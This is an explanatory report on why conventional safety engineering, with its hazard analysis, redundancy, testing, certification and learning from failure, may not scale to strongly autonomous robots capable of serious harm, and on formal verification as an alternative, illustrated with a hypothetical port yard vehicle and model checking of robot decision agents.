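# Why conventional engineering may not scale to strongly autonomous robots that can do serious harm

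## What conventional safety engineering does, and what a strongly autonomous robot is

Safety engineering aims to keep machines from injuring people and damaging things. Its usual method, which this report calls conventional practice, is older than robots. Engineers write down what a machine must do, work out how it could hurt someone, remove those dangers or fence them off, test the result, have it approved, and change it when something goes wrong in use. Some roboticists and computer scientists argue that this method fails for robots that make their own decisions in open surroundings and can do serious harm when they decide badly. They argue that such robots need mathematically precise verification.

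### The conventional process on a caged welding arm

Safety engineers take their vocabulary from documents like ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards. It defines harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment, a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. In this vocabulary, a system is safe if society currently tolerates the risk that remains.

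Engineers begin by setting out the requirements, which cover what the arm is for, its normal and unusual sequences of movement, the space it may sweep, and how workers will interact with it. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, puts these at the start of the risk assessment in its technical manual on industrial robots, along with misuse that a designer could reasonably expect. The designer, as well as the supervisor, therefore has to account for a worker who climbs the fence to fetch a dropped part.

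The next step is hazard analysis, in which a team lists the tasks each worker will do near the arm and then the hazards of each task: a blow from the arm, crushing against a fixture, electric shock, fumes, and sparks. The tasks include jobs unrelated to welding, such as changing a lamp above the cell. OSHA calls for a separate assessment even for two identical arms in one plant, because one may stand beside a wall and the other beside a walkway.

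For each hazard, the team estimates severity and probability, compares the resulting risk with a target, and reduces the risk until it meets the target, which is sometimes a number. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) gives a sample target for a vehicle of fewer than one accident per million hours of driving in daylight on major highways. Measuring that rate directly would mean running an unverified machine among people for a very long time, so engineers break the target down into reliability figures for the sensors, the actuators (motors and brakes) and the control system. If a fault in any of these could cause an accident by itself, their failure rates must add up to less than one per million hours, and the brake maker might be allowed a fifth of that total.

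ISO/IEC prefer changing the machine's design to adding guards, and guards to instructions, because guards can fail or be bypassed, and people do not always follow instructions. For the welding arm, the designer might choose a slower arm, then add a fence with a gate that stops the arm when the gate opens, and then train the workers.

Engineers use redundancy and margin to make the design tolerant of faults. For redundancy, they give the gate two switches, either of which stops the arm. If each switch fails once in 10,000 openings and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million. But *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that run on learned software, warns that redundant components may share a power supply, a calibration or a piece of software, in which case they could fail together much more often. Engineers also add margin. If the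 arm takes half a second to stop and a person walks at 1.6 metres a second, a light beam that triggers the stop must be more than 0.8 metres from the arm, and a careful designer puts it further out.

Engineers then test the switch first, then the controller, then the arm, and finally the complete cell, running on the factory's power supply and beside its machines. OSHA calls for this last test before the first start-up, and for periodic checks afterwards of how quickly the arm stops and whether anyone has altered its safety settings.

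Certification is a judgment by an independent body that a system complies with the regulations. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a legal assessment more than a scientific one. Certification relies on standards, which are documents, usually written by panels of experts, that explain how to show compliance.

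Much of the knowledge comes from the last step, correction after failure. In July 1984 an operator with 15 years' experience entered the cell of a hydraulic robot at an American die-casting plant, apparently to clean scrap off the floor. The robot pinned him against a steel post, and he died five days later. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes what federal investigators found about a month afterwards. The cell's safety rails left unguarded gaps of 32 and 19 inches at the ends. The post was a "safety pole", meant to block the arm if it swung out of control, but it had created the spot where the arm could crush someone. The company replaced the rails with a fence that covered the gaps. The investigators recommended full enclosures, no posts, and slow speeds whenever a programmer must work inside. OSHA's manual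 now caps that speed at 250 millimetres a second.

The safety record since then looks good, as far as anyone can tell. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in 26 years, four of them involving welding robots, and 24 of the 41 records mention maintenance. Each period of five or six years had between seven and nine deaths, while worldwide installations of industrial robots rose from about 50,000 a year to 400,000. The comparison is loose because the deaths are American and were found by keyword search, while the installations are worldwide, but the pattern is roughly what one would expect if the method works.

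### Why it works there

The arm's task is bounded. According to OSHA, its movements are predictable as long as the workpiece and the surroundings stay the same. This predictability allows a team to finish its list of hazards. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, 2021) explains that much current certification assumes the set of hazards is finite, that engineers can identify it beforehand, and that it will not change over the life of the system.

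The layout of the workplace is also known, including its walls and walkways, and the employer controls who comes in. ISO/IEC acknowledge that homes and public places often allow less control, since the training and protective equipment of a workplace may be missing there. The current international standard for industrial robots, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes household products and service robots that the public can reach. Even in workplaces, robots that operate outside cages cause their own kinds of accidents. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) counts 77 accidents in US severe-injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Of these, 23 involved mobile robots and mostly resulted in broken legs and feet.

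A human can stop the arm, too. A programmer inside the cell holds a three-position switch, and the arm moves only while the switch is in the middle position, so it stops if the programmer either lets go or clenches in panic. Just as important, stopping is usually harmless, since an arm that freezes halfway through a weld spoils only a door frame. It was not harmless in the 1984 accident, when the stalled robot kept pressing against the operator's chest and his colleagues could not free him until someone fetched a control unit from another robot.

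A factory, an industry and a society can also survive the failures of conventional industrial robots and study them. A bad accident with a caged arm may kill a worker, but investigators can enter the cell the next month, measure the gaps and tell every other factory what they found. There is time to turn the lessons into standards. Work on the latest revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

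### Autonomy and harm potential

Fisher calls a system autonomous if it makes its own decisions and acts on its own, without direct human intervention. A "decision" here means that software selects one of several actions based on its current estimate of the situation; it doesn't imply a mind. Fisher distinguishes autonomous systems from automatic ones, which carry out prescribed activities with options generally fixed in advance, and from adaptive ones, such as a feedback controller that holds a speed by constantly correcting the throttle.

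*Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023) says more bluntly that an automatic system does exactly as programmed, while an autonomous one can make choices. Taken literally, this distinction fails, because a driverless car's computer also executes its program exactly. The difference lies in what the designers decided beforehand. They wrote the welding arm's movements, but for the car they wrote, or trained, a procedure for choosing movements, and nobody listed all the situations in which it would run. Autonomy in this sense depends on a robot's surroundings as much as on its software. Leahy and colleagues accordingly class a robot in an assembly plant as automated, even if it works alone and rather cleverly, because strict control of its surroundings makes all its decisions predictable.

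A strongly autonomous robot is one that makes and carries out its own decisions, without direct human intervention, in situations its designers did not list. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, mention building such robots for places that are too remote for direct human control or too dangerous for people, for work that is too long or repetitive for them, and for tasks that need faster reactions than theirs. These uses already put some strain on conventional practice, because in nearly all of them the person who might have pressed the stop button is far away, inattentive or too slow.

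Harm potential is the severity of the worst credible consequences of a robot's mistakes, regardless of their likelihood. Ordinary risk assessment multiplies severity by likelihood, or does something similar. Separating them is useful for strongly autonomous robots because the likelihood is often unknown. "Environmental harm" here means harm to the people, property, other machines and nature around a robot. Pollution is one kind of environmental harm. ISO/IEC's definition of harm uses "environment" more narrowly, listing it separately from people and property.

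A robot vacuum cleaner shows why the two scales need separating. It runs with nobody watching and picks its own path around the furniture, so its level of autonomy is high, but its scope, Fisher and colleagues' term for the range of functions a system handles by itself, is small. It is unlikely to do anything worse than trip someone or ruin a rug. The caged welding robot has almost no autonomy but enough force to kill. Dixon observes in *Verifying Autonomous Robots* that the welding robot's confined space and the vacuum cleaner's small capabilities help keep them safe.

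A driverless car ranks high on both autonomy and capacity for harm, because it chooses its own actions among strangers at speeds that can kill people. (The standard scale of driving automation, from the engineering body SAE International, avoids the word "autonomy".) A general-purpose humanoid is probably more autonomous, because its scope is wider. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that general-purpose robots must interpret open-ended instructions and handle objects of uncertain properties. It adds that they have no universally safe way to stop, because a robot that freezes while balancing or carrying a load may fall or drop the load. A humanoid's worst accident is likely to be less severe than a car's, but a humanoid can have accidents in many more ways.

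### A yard vehicle in a port

As a hypothetical example, a port uses a driverless vehicle, built with ordinary technology, to carry containers between its cranes and storage rows. A dispatch computer assigns it a job, such as taking a container from the quay to row 12, and the vehicle's software chooses the route, the speed, and whether to wait behind a parked truck or go around. Cameras and laser sensors feed a neural network that identifies people and vehicles, a planning program selects a path, and a conventional controller steers and brakes. The vehicle weighs 50 tonnes when loaded and has a top speed of 30 kilometres an hour.

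The vehicle shares its lanes with dock workers on foot, mechanics, and truck drivers who may never have visited the port. A supervisor in a control room watches twenty such vehicles and can halt any of them, but rarely within the second or two needed to prevent an accident. Some of the containers hold fuel or toxic chemicals, and the harbour is a few metres away. A bad mistake could kill a worker, topple equipment or poison the water.

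The port has a fence, speed limits and a rulebook, which make conventional safety engineering easier to apply there than on a city street. But the vehicle's stopping distance still depends on the ground. From top speed, it travels about 9 metres after its brakes engage if it decelerates at 4 metres per second squared, and about 17 metres on a wet and oily surface that allows only half that deceleration. Any claim that the vehicle always stops in time therefore relies on an environmental assumption about the ground. An environmental assumption is a condition on the surroundings that a safety argument takes as true.

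Even engineers sometimes confuse verification with validation. Suppose the port's specification, its precise statement of what the vehicle must and must not do, requires the vehicle to stop at least three metres short of any person in its lane. Verification checks whether the vehicle meets the specification. Validation checks whether the specification, and the vehicle built to it, are what people need. Dixon describes verification as building the system right and validation as building the right system. Three metres may be too little for someone who is walking towards the vehicle. "In its lane" does not cover a mechanic who is crouching at the edge and about to stand up. Stopping may be the wrong thing to do underneath a container that a crane is lowering. A vehicle could pass verification and still fail in all three cases. The safety pole of 1984 was a mistake of this sort. It might well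 have blocked a runaway arm, as intended, but nobody had asked what else it would do.

Fisher rejects the view that assuring autonomous robots takes only "a straight-forward application of existing approaches". The long record of software working without proof counts against him. The computer scientist Tony Hoare asked how software had become so reliable without it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie credited better programming languages, inspection and testing, but wondered how long Hoare's question would stay valid as software grew more complex. Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock (2019) take up that doubt for robots in *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods*. One response is to prove, by mathematics or by exhaustive computer search over a model, that the robot's behaviour meets its specification. Another is to extend conventional practice with new standards, far more testing and structured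 arguments for safety. A third is to limit where the robot goes and what it can do, and to add a simple, trusted monitor that takes control before the robot leaves a safe range. Many people combine these responses. They disagree about how much testing can show, whether anyone can write down what the robot must do and what it will meet, and how far a proof about a model applies to a real, moving 50-tonne machine.

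## The view that conventional practice fails as autonomy and possible harm grow

Armando Tacchella, a computer engineer at the University of Genoa, told Muehlhauser (2014), in *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems*, that he did not expect to see strongly autonomous robots in use until someone could show convincingly that they were harmless to their environment. Aircraft makers rely on what he called "correct-by-construction" design, intended to keep errors out from the start, and on equipment that is "proven in use" through a long record of good service. Tacchella thought these two methods would not be enough for robots. He expected makers of robots that have little autonomy, or are unlikely to do serious harm, to continue using ordinary risk analysis and accept some accidents as part of a trade-off. For strongly autonomous robots that could do serious harm, he expected "a strong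 deterrent" against extending traditional practice to domains it cannot handle.

This view combines a forecast about what companies and governments will dare to release with a technical claim that conventional practice stops working. Either could be true without the other. The technical claim rests on five mechanisms of unequal strength, only some of which Tacchella mentioned.

### Situations multiply

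The ground under the port's yard vehicle may be wet or dry, low sun may or may not shine into its cameras, and a person may or may not be within ten metres. Each additional independent yes-or-no condition like these doubles the number of combinations. Twenty conditions give 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and a simulator that spends one minute on each finishes in two years. Thirty conditions give about a billion, which would take some 2,000 years. A thousand computers would cut that to two years, but ten more conditions would raise it to 2,000 again.

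These are only snapshots, and danger often depends on what happened before. If a mechanic walked behind a container ten seconds ago and hasn't come out, the lane is less safe than an empty one, though the cameras record the same picture. Two successive snapshots, with 20 conditions in each, can combine in 2⁴⁰ ways, or about a trillion. Roboticists have traditionally treated safety as keeping the robot and its surroundings out of a set of unsafe physical states. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) adds hazards that depend on a wider context as it unfolds, including what is happening in the scene as well as where things are. A panel of engineers from the car and robot industries at an SAE International congress this year similarly concluded that it is not feasible to list every possible scenario in advance (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, *Embodied AI in Action*, 2026).

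The huge number of possible combinations is weaker evidence against testing than it seems, because ordinary software also has an astronomical number of states and much of it works. Many combinations make no difference. The colour of a container, for example, has no effect on braking. Eight well-chosen runs can include every pairing of values among 30 yes-or-no conditions, so a tester can look for failures that need only two conditions with few tests. But nobody knows beforehand whether the worst accident needs two conditions or seven. Testers also can't safely assume that similar situations will turn out alike, because a neural network may classify two nearly identical pictures differently. Engineers avoided these problems in the welding cell by removing conditions with a fence and a fixed workpiece, but they can't remove most of the conditions in an open setting.

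Sandor Veres, a control engineer at the University of Sheffield, told Muehlhauser in *Sandor Veres on autonomous agents* that a more complex environment makes a robot's possible responses harder both to test and to verify formally. Tacchella agreed that verification before deployment would probably not be enough to keep a strongly autonomous robot safe, partly because the number of states explodes and partly because the situations the robot will meet are hard to describe.

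### Levitt's argument and Platzer's reply

Counting combinations of conditions requires a list of those conditions. Levitt argued in a 1999 position paper that no such list could exist for robots outdoors, on roads and in homes. Muehlhauser quotes the paper at length in *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems*. Commercial robots at the time chose their actions mostly by control theory, in which a program compares measurements with a model of what can happen and corrects the difference. Levitt argued that designers cannot supply models in advance for every object and event in an uncontrolled place. He added that a robot cannot simply halt whenever it meets something unexpected or ambiguous, because halting would be impractical and sometimes unsafe.

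His remedy was decision theory. For each available action, the robot estimates the probability of each outcome, multiplies it by a value for that outcome and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose the yard vehicle detects a low shape that is 98 per cent likely to be a tarpaulin and 2 per cent likely to be a crouching mechanic. Its designers have scored a fatal collision at −10,000 and a short delay at −1. Driving on then has an expected value of −200. Slowing to walking pace, if that always prevents the collision, has an expected value of −1, so the vehicle slows down without its designers having had to foresee this particular situation.

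André Platzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who builds tools for proving properties of moving machines, agreed with Levitt that robots in uncertain surroundings need stronger safety arguments, but rejected his reasoning. Levitt had argued that control theory would fail because it needs models, yet decision theory needs even more of them. Platzer called it inconclusive to argue that "the cure to using models is to use more models". In the tarpaulin example, the 2 per cent comes from a model of how often mechanics crouch in lanes and how a camera image should change that belief. The −10,000 comes from a model of how bad each outcome would be, and the assumption that slowing down prevents the collision comes from a model of the brakes.

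Platzer also had practical objections. Even simple planning problems are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all of them quickly, and a correct decision is useless if it arrives half an hour late. He therefore wanted robots to have safe responses that engineers had verified beforehand. Levitt thought the values would be manageable because only a few classes of thing matter to a robot's task, such as roads, traffic signals, humans and animals, but Platzer thought they were hard to choose. ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, uses decision theory, and after its designers had done years of skilled work, Platzer still saw an interim version that was mathematically "optimal" but that nobody would have wanted.

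Levitt also claimed that almost no uncertainty about a robot's behaviour would remain if its perceptions were certain. Platzer answered with the example of a surgical robot for operations at the base of the skull. Its developers had followed best practice for safety-critical systems and scrutinised its controllers. A collaborator at Johns Hopkins University used Platzer's software and found two subtle flaws in the controllers. One was a timing error caused by the robot's inertia, and both would have existed even with perfect sensors.

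Platzer's reply shows that decision theory doesn't remove the need for models, but it doesn't show that anyone can model a port. He deals with unforeseen objects by describing them very loosely. In his work on ground robots, an obstacle may move anywhere as long as it stays below some maximum speed. That description covers a dog or a rolling drum that no designer thought of, which greatly weakens Levitt's point about lists, at least for collisions. It doesn't help with a container that leaks when the vehicle brakes hard.

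### Nobody is left to catch the mistakes

Suppose society tolerates one serious injury per 10 million hours of operation from some kind of machine, and every dangerous error injures someone unless a supervisor catches it. If the supervisor catches 99 out of 100 of these errors, the machine can make one per 100,000 hours. Without the supervisor, it can make only one per 10 million hours, so it must make dangerous errors 100 times less often to be as safe as before. The larger the share of errors the supervisor caught, the greater the improvement engineers must make.

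Tacchella made this point by comparing driverless cars with aircraft. An autopilot can fail, but a highly trained pilot is there to take over. He asked whether anyone could ensure that a driverless car, with no operator ready at the emergency stop, would never behave hazardously.

Keeping a nominal supervisor may not help much. The person in the port's control room watches twenty vehicles. If each vehicle makes a dangerous error once per 100,000 hours, the fleet makes one every 5,000 hours, or about once in seven months of round-the-clock work, and the supervisor has a second or two to notice. It would be very optimistic to assume that the supervisor catches 99 errors in 100. If the supervisor catches only one in two, the vehicles must make dangerous errors 50 times less often than the original calculation allowed.

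Levitt's doubt about halting applies to the stop button, the supervisor's main tool. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) gives some evidence by comparing ways for a safety filter, a program that overrides the robot near a hazard, to intervene. Without a filter, the robot completed its task 45 per cent of the time, with a hazard rate of 27 per cent. A filter that made it hold still cut the hazard rate to below 4 per cent, but also cut the success rate to 15 per cent. Making the robot retreat instead kept the success rate about 30 percentage points higher than holding still and was, as far as the experiment could measure, just as safe. Halting was therefore safe but wasteful in this experiment, which supports Levitt's doubt about its efficiency but not about its safety. Whether halting is safe depends on the task. *Building Trustworthy Household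 Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) describes robots that detect a danger too late, or whose fallback does not work given their load and surroundings.

This mechanism is weaker when designers keep a person involved, as they often do. The case studies in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) include a mine-inspection drone that still needs human oversight, a fire-fighting drone with a supervisor, and a nuclear inspection robot for which people set the goals and remain responsible for safety. The mechanism also leaves out the errors that people introduce. Replacing a tired driver with a machine removes the driver's mistakes along with his vigilance, which may be a net benefit on some tasks.

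### Learning from failure has conditions

Fixing problems after a failure, as at the die-casting plant in 1984, works when people can survive such failures, undo most of the damage and keep them from happening often.

The last of these conditions is harder to meet with a fleet of identical robots. If 10,000 robots each work 5,000 hours a year, and a flaw in their shared software causes a serious accident once per million hours, the fleet runs 50 million hours a year and has about one such accident a week. About a dozen more accidents happen if engineers take three months to find and fix the flaw. In a small fleet, accidents can be too rare to learn from. A company with 100 robots that work the same hours and meet the target of one serious injury per 10 million hours would wait 20 years, on average, for the first one.

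The damage may also be impossible to undo. In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat recovery from failure and resistance to failure as separate safety properties, because physical actions are typically irreversible. *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering*, an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, says that autonomous machines in changing surroundings must make irreversible decisions with very low failure rates. Its example is a Mars rover that nobody on Earth can steer directly.

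However, engineers can still learn from failures that do serious harm. Airlines became much safer by studying crashes that killed hundreds of people. Engineers can learn as much from near misses as from accidents, and near misses are more common. Shared software also helps, because a maker can send a correction to every robot overnight, whereas each factory that read about the 1984 accident had to build its own fence. Learning from failures stops being enough when even one failure would do unacceptable harm, or when failures happen faster than engineers can fix their causes.

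### Harm with every part working

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an accident, such as the welding arm striking a worker, and works down through the combinations of faults that could cause it. Engineers estimate the probability of each fault and from these calculate the probability of the accident. The figure of one joint failure in 100 million openings for the gate's two switches assumed that the switches fail independently. If only one in a hundred of a switch's failures has a cause that disables both switches, such as a flooded cable duct, the two fail together about 100 times as often. Engineers have long known about this and add common causes to the tree.

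They work less well for accidents in which nothing fails. Suppose the yard vehicle correctly stops for a worker. The truck driver behind it cannot see the worker, loses patience, pulls out to pass and hits him. Every sensor, brake and line of code worked as designed, so there is no fault to enter at the bottom of the fault tree.

Platzer described a real case of this kind, in which a ground robot whose controller was built without formal verification sometimes ran into obstacles during a dry run. Its designers had allowed for moving agents and stationary walls, but not for something coming fast around a corner, out of the robot's view. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* describes several ways to reach the same result, in which the robot loses its protection even though each component behaves as designed within its own scope. For instance, the robot may miss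 a dangerous property of an object or apply a correct rule to outdated information. The household examples are thought experiments, though the paper ties them to documented incidents and physical tests.

Feng and colleagues argue that analysing a system part by part is not enough. A program that recognises objects can be harmless on a server but dangerous when it steers a machine, because the machine's motion can amplify an error before anything corrects it. Separate parts are also becoming harder to identify. Li and colleagues report that the industry is moving from separate programs for perception and planning towards "end-to-end" models, which do both and are harder to interpret. In a vehicle that uses such a model, the box in the fault tree marked "fails to detect person" may not correspond to any component.

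One tool safety engineers have against this is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a form of hazard analysis that looks for unsafe interactions and commands, whether or not anything has broken. Feng and colleagues place STPA within the existing functional-safety tradition, but add that work in that tradition has concentrated on hardware and basic system software, below the level at which a robot makes decisions. The mechanism is therefore a strong argument against using fault trees alone, and a weaker one against conventional practice as a whole.

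### The robot changes after certification

A certificate applies to the machine that the certifier examined. A welding arm wears in ways that maintenance staff can measure. A robot with a learned controller can change enough in an afternoon that its certificate no longer applies, either because it keeps learning in use or because its maker sends it new software. Feng and colleagues describe whole fleets that are connected to shared models and receive updates over the air.

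Suppose the maker of the yard vehicle releases a new version every two weeks and the certifier needs three months to assess one. By the time the certifier approves a version, the maker has released six more. Operating experience also builds up too slowly to assess a version before the next one replaces it. A thousand vehicles that each work 5,000 hours a year gather fewer than 200,000 hours on each version, about a fiftieth of the 10 million hours over which society tolerates one injury.

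Engineers need not throw away all the old evidence after every change. The computer scientist Diana Spears described to MIRI a method called incremental re-verification, which rechecks only the part of a robot's plan that learning has altered and whatever depends on that part. This works when the change has a clear boundary, such as one condition in one step. But retraining a neural network can shift millions of numbers at once, which may leave no small part to check.

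A robot can also become less safe without any change to its software if its surroundings drift from the conditions in which engineers tested it. Li and colleagues' panel listed this drift among the things that established methods must now cover, and noted that many standards were written before machines that learn were common. The panel wanted to keep and adapt hazard analysis, requirements tracing and layered protection, and did not conclude that the established methods had failed.

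### Why the argument needs both autonomy and harm

A robot vacuum cleaner meets as many combinations of conditions as the yard vehicle does. It can also trip someone while working perfectly, and its maker can replace its software overnight. The first two difficulties come from autonomy in open surroundings, and the third comes from the software that makes autonomy possible. The maker can still use conventional practice because people will tolerate damage such as a ruined rug.

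Engineers are limited in how much they can learn from failure mainly because some failures would do serious harm. This applies even to a dam, which makes no decisions but whose collapse would be too harmful to accept as a way of learning how to build one. Losing the human supervisor is a problem because of both autonomy and potential harm, since autonomy removes the person who would catch errors and the severity of the harm makes catching them more important.

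Engineers can build a dam without trial and error because they can calculate the load on it and add a wide margin. They can sell a robot vacuum cleaner without knowing every situation it will meet because its mistakes do little harm. With a strongly autonomous robot that can kill, they can neither calculate the likelihood of the worst accident nor accept waiting to observe it. This is the best reason for Tacchella's double condition, and a stronger argument than any of the five mechanisms alone. Whether proof would do better is still an open question, because a proof also needs a description of the robot's surroundings.

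### The US Air Force in 2010 and in 2026

*Technology Horizons* (2010), a research plan by the U.S. Air Force's chief scientist, Werner Dahm, argued that the service could certify only relatively low levels of autonomy because it lacked suitable verification and validation methods. An autonomous system might receive so many different inputs that testers could try only a negligible fraction of them. Dahm saw more potential in autonomy than in any other technology he reviewed, but he wrote that new methods might take a decade or more. He also worried that adversaries would gain an advantage by skipping certification. These were Dahm's own views, not official policy, though he told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the problem was his highest priority for extra research money. Two years later, Hinchman and colleagues, whom MIRI quotes, wrote that full testing of Air Force systems was becoming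 impossible, and that safety had come to mean that a system "appears to be safe" after a certain amount of testing.

The limit on autonomy has since moved a long way. AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. In June 2026 the Air Force cleared for production its first Collaborative Combat Aircraft, semi-autonomous drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. Six companies will compete to supply the software that flies them, according to Scanlon (2026), *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*.

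The service seems to have got this far more by keeping people involved and testing in a different order than by finding the methods Dahm asked for. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) describes a test in which one of the new drones flew under the tactical control of a crewed fighter. In *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026), Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said that simulations and exercises would be the key to building operators' trust. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit that experiments with the drones, spoke in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon* of trying out ideas "rather than worrying about validation and verification of system requirements". He was talking about the stage after the manufacturers' own development tests, so he was not proposing to drop verification, but the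 emphasis has still changed strikingly since 2010.

At a 2026 conference covered in Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness* (2026), officials said that the United States could no longer keep pace with its adversaries through long, step-by-step procurement. This pressure for speed is only indirect evidence against Tacchella's forecast of a strong deterrent, because the drones are semi-autonomous and armed forces accept risks that a delivery company could not. Muehlhauser had asked him in 2014 whether economic and military incentives would really allow time for safety research to catch up. Tacchella replied that engineers knew that kind of pressure very well, and that he could not rule out something bad happening once autonomous robots reached the market.

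## The view that safety should be proved

Supporters of proof point out that a proof covers every case in the model, whereas testing only samples what a robot might do. No simulator can run through every combination of conditions in a port, but a formula can cover infinitely many cases. For example, a vehicle that brakes steadily at b metres per second squared from a speed of v metres per second stops in v²/2b metres, whatever the speed, as long as the brakes deliver b. A tester who had measured the stopping distance at 8 and 10 metres per second could only make a sensible guess about 9 and 12.

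Supporters of proving safety disagree about how much proof a robot needs. In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck (2021) recommends formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for describing software and reasoning about it, as one tool among others. Platzer told Muehlhauser that robot designers "desperately need analytic support", because there are more ways to get a robot subtly wrong than to get it right. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) go furthest in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, arguing that developers of the riskiest AI systems should have to show, with numbers, that those systems are safe, and that experimental tests alone can't show it.

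### What a proof promises

These proofs all show that if the environment satisfies an assumption φ, the robot's behaviour satisfies a requirement ψ. Platzer writes this as φ → [α]ψ, where α is the whole system, including the software and the physics of the machine, and [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every possible run of α. For the port's yard vehicle, φ might be that the vehicle starts far enough from an obstacle to stop, that its brakes always deliver at least b, and that the obstacle stands still. Then ψ would be that the vehicle never passes the obstacle's position.

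The arrow means that the theorem guarantees safety only when its assumptions hold. If oil on the ground halves the braking force, the theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to that vehicle. Platzer told Muehlhauser that verification reduces the correctness of such a machine to the question of whether its designers got the model right. This is useful because a designer with a perfect model can still choose the wrong braking point, and a proof rules out that error. It does not protect against a false assumption or a badly chosen requirement.

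Stronger assumptions, φ, make the proof easier but the result less useful. The proof for Platzer's ground-robot model has to assume a maximum speed for obstacles. A tester can leave an assumption like this unstated for years, because omitting it doesn't make any test fail.

### Checking why an agent acts

Michael Fisher and his colleagues Dennis and Webster apply proof to the robot's decisions. They start from a layered design in which one small program, the agent, makes the important choices, and ordinary control software carries them out. The yard vehicle's agent would choose whether to wait behind a parked truck or go around it, and leave the steering to a controller. This separation makes an exhaustive search feasible. A pedestrian's position can take infinitely many values, but the agent receives only an alert indicating whether someone is within ten metres.

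The agent's program keeps explicit lists of beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief is a statement the program records as true, perhaps wrongly. A desire is a long-term goal, and an intention is a goal the program is now pursuing. All three are entries in a computer's memory, and the method doesn't require them to be anything more. The programmer also writes plans, which are rules for reacting to events. For example, if the yard vehicle's agent has the goal of reaching row 12 and believes that a truck is parked ahead and the passing lane is empty, a plan might make it adopt the intention to overtake.

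An engineer who wants to check this agent begins by writing down a requirement in a logic that has symbols for belief and intention as well as for time. Using B for "the agent believes" and I for "the agent intends", the requirement might be:

always (B person_in_passing_lane → not I overtake)

The engineer then works out what information can reach the agent from outside. Suppose the agent can learn about only three things: a parked truck, a person in the passing lane, and a new job from the dispatch computer. Each time the agent updates its beliefs, it may receive any combination of the three, including none, so there are eight possibilities per update and 8⁵, or 32,768, possible histories after five updates. Many of these histories leave the agent with identical beliefs and intentions, though, and a search need not explore the same state twice.

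A model checker called AJPF carries out the search. It runs the agent's own code instead of a simplified model of it, and follows both branches wherever a piece of information might or might not arrive. If any branch breaks the requirement, AJPF returns that run as a counterexample. Here it might return a run in which the lane is empty at the first update, so the agent adopts the intention to overtake. A mechanic then steps into the lane before the second update. After that update the agent believes that a person is there, but no plan removes its intention to overtake. A tester would have caught this only by thinking to have someone step out between the two updates.

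Similarly, Fisher's group found bugs in a satellite agent they had written when they failed to prove that it would always eventually get back on its path. In one bug, a request for the satellite to move elsewhere could arrive while the agent was recovering from a broken fuel line, and the agent then tried to send the satellite to two places at once.

So far the engineer has assumed nothing about the world, so the conclusions are modest. For a robot that searches rubble for survivors, Fisher, Dennis and Webster verified that whenever the agent believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. A survivor may still be lying under the rubble where the sensors can't detect them. If the engineer also assumes that the sensors and motors work correctly, it follows that the robot actually finds the person or the area really is empty. Less can be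 proved when the assumptions are weakened. With the satellite, once the researchers allowed for irreparable thruster faults, they could no longer prove that the agent would eventually believe it was permanently back on its path. They could still prove that it would eventually either believe this or have told ground control about the problem.

The same approach extends to teams of robots. In a version with a second robot that lifts rubble, engineers check each agent separately and then combine the results by logical deduction, so they don't have to search through every combined state of the two. The deduction requires further assumptions about the radio link between the robots.

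Ordinary software verification checks what a program does and when. Fisher's group also checks why, and their general rule is that an agent never intends a goal it believes will eventually lead to something bad. Suppose the yard vehicle overtakes a truck and hits a mechanic. If the agent had no record of the mechanic, engineers should look at the cameras and the neural network that interprets them. If it had a record and overtook anyway, they should look at its plans. A video of the accident might look the same in both cases, but a successful model check rules out the faulty plan before the vehicle drives.

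Fisher, Dennis and Webster regard a robot that knowingly chooses a dangerous option as a more serious matter than one that blunders into danger. They compare the agent to a pilot. Aircraft certifiers usually assume that a properly informed pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe, but with an agent they can check. This is a good argument for having a readable agent, though anyone the robot injures is hurt just as badly either way. The guarantee covers only the agent's choices, and outcomes also depend on how accurate its beliefs are. They treat that accuracy as a separate problem, and for a vehicle whose beliefs come from a neural network it is probably the larger one.

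They also used the method to check an agent for an unmanned aircraft against the rules that human pilots follow. They translated three of Britain's Rules of the Air into logic and verified that the agent obeyed them in a simulated environment. One rule requires two aircraft that meet head-on to turn right. Another requires aircraft near an aerodrome to make all turns to the left unless told otherwise, so the written rules seem to clash if two aircraft meet head-on beside an aerodrome. The formal version of the left-turn rule avoids the clash by covering only turns for navigation. The group reported that this kind of work can expose inconsistencies in the rules.

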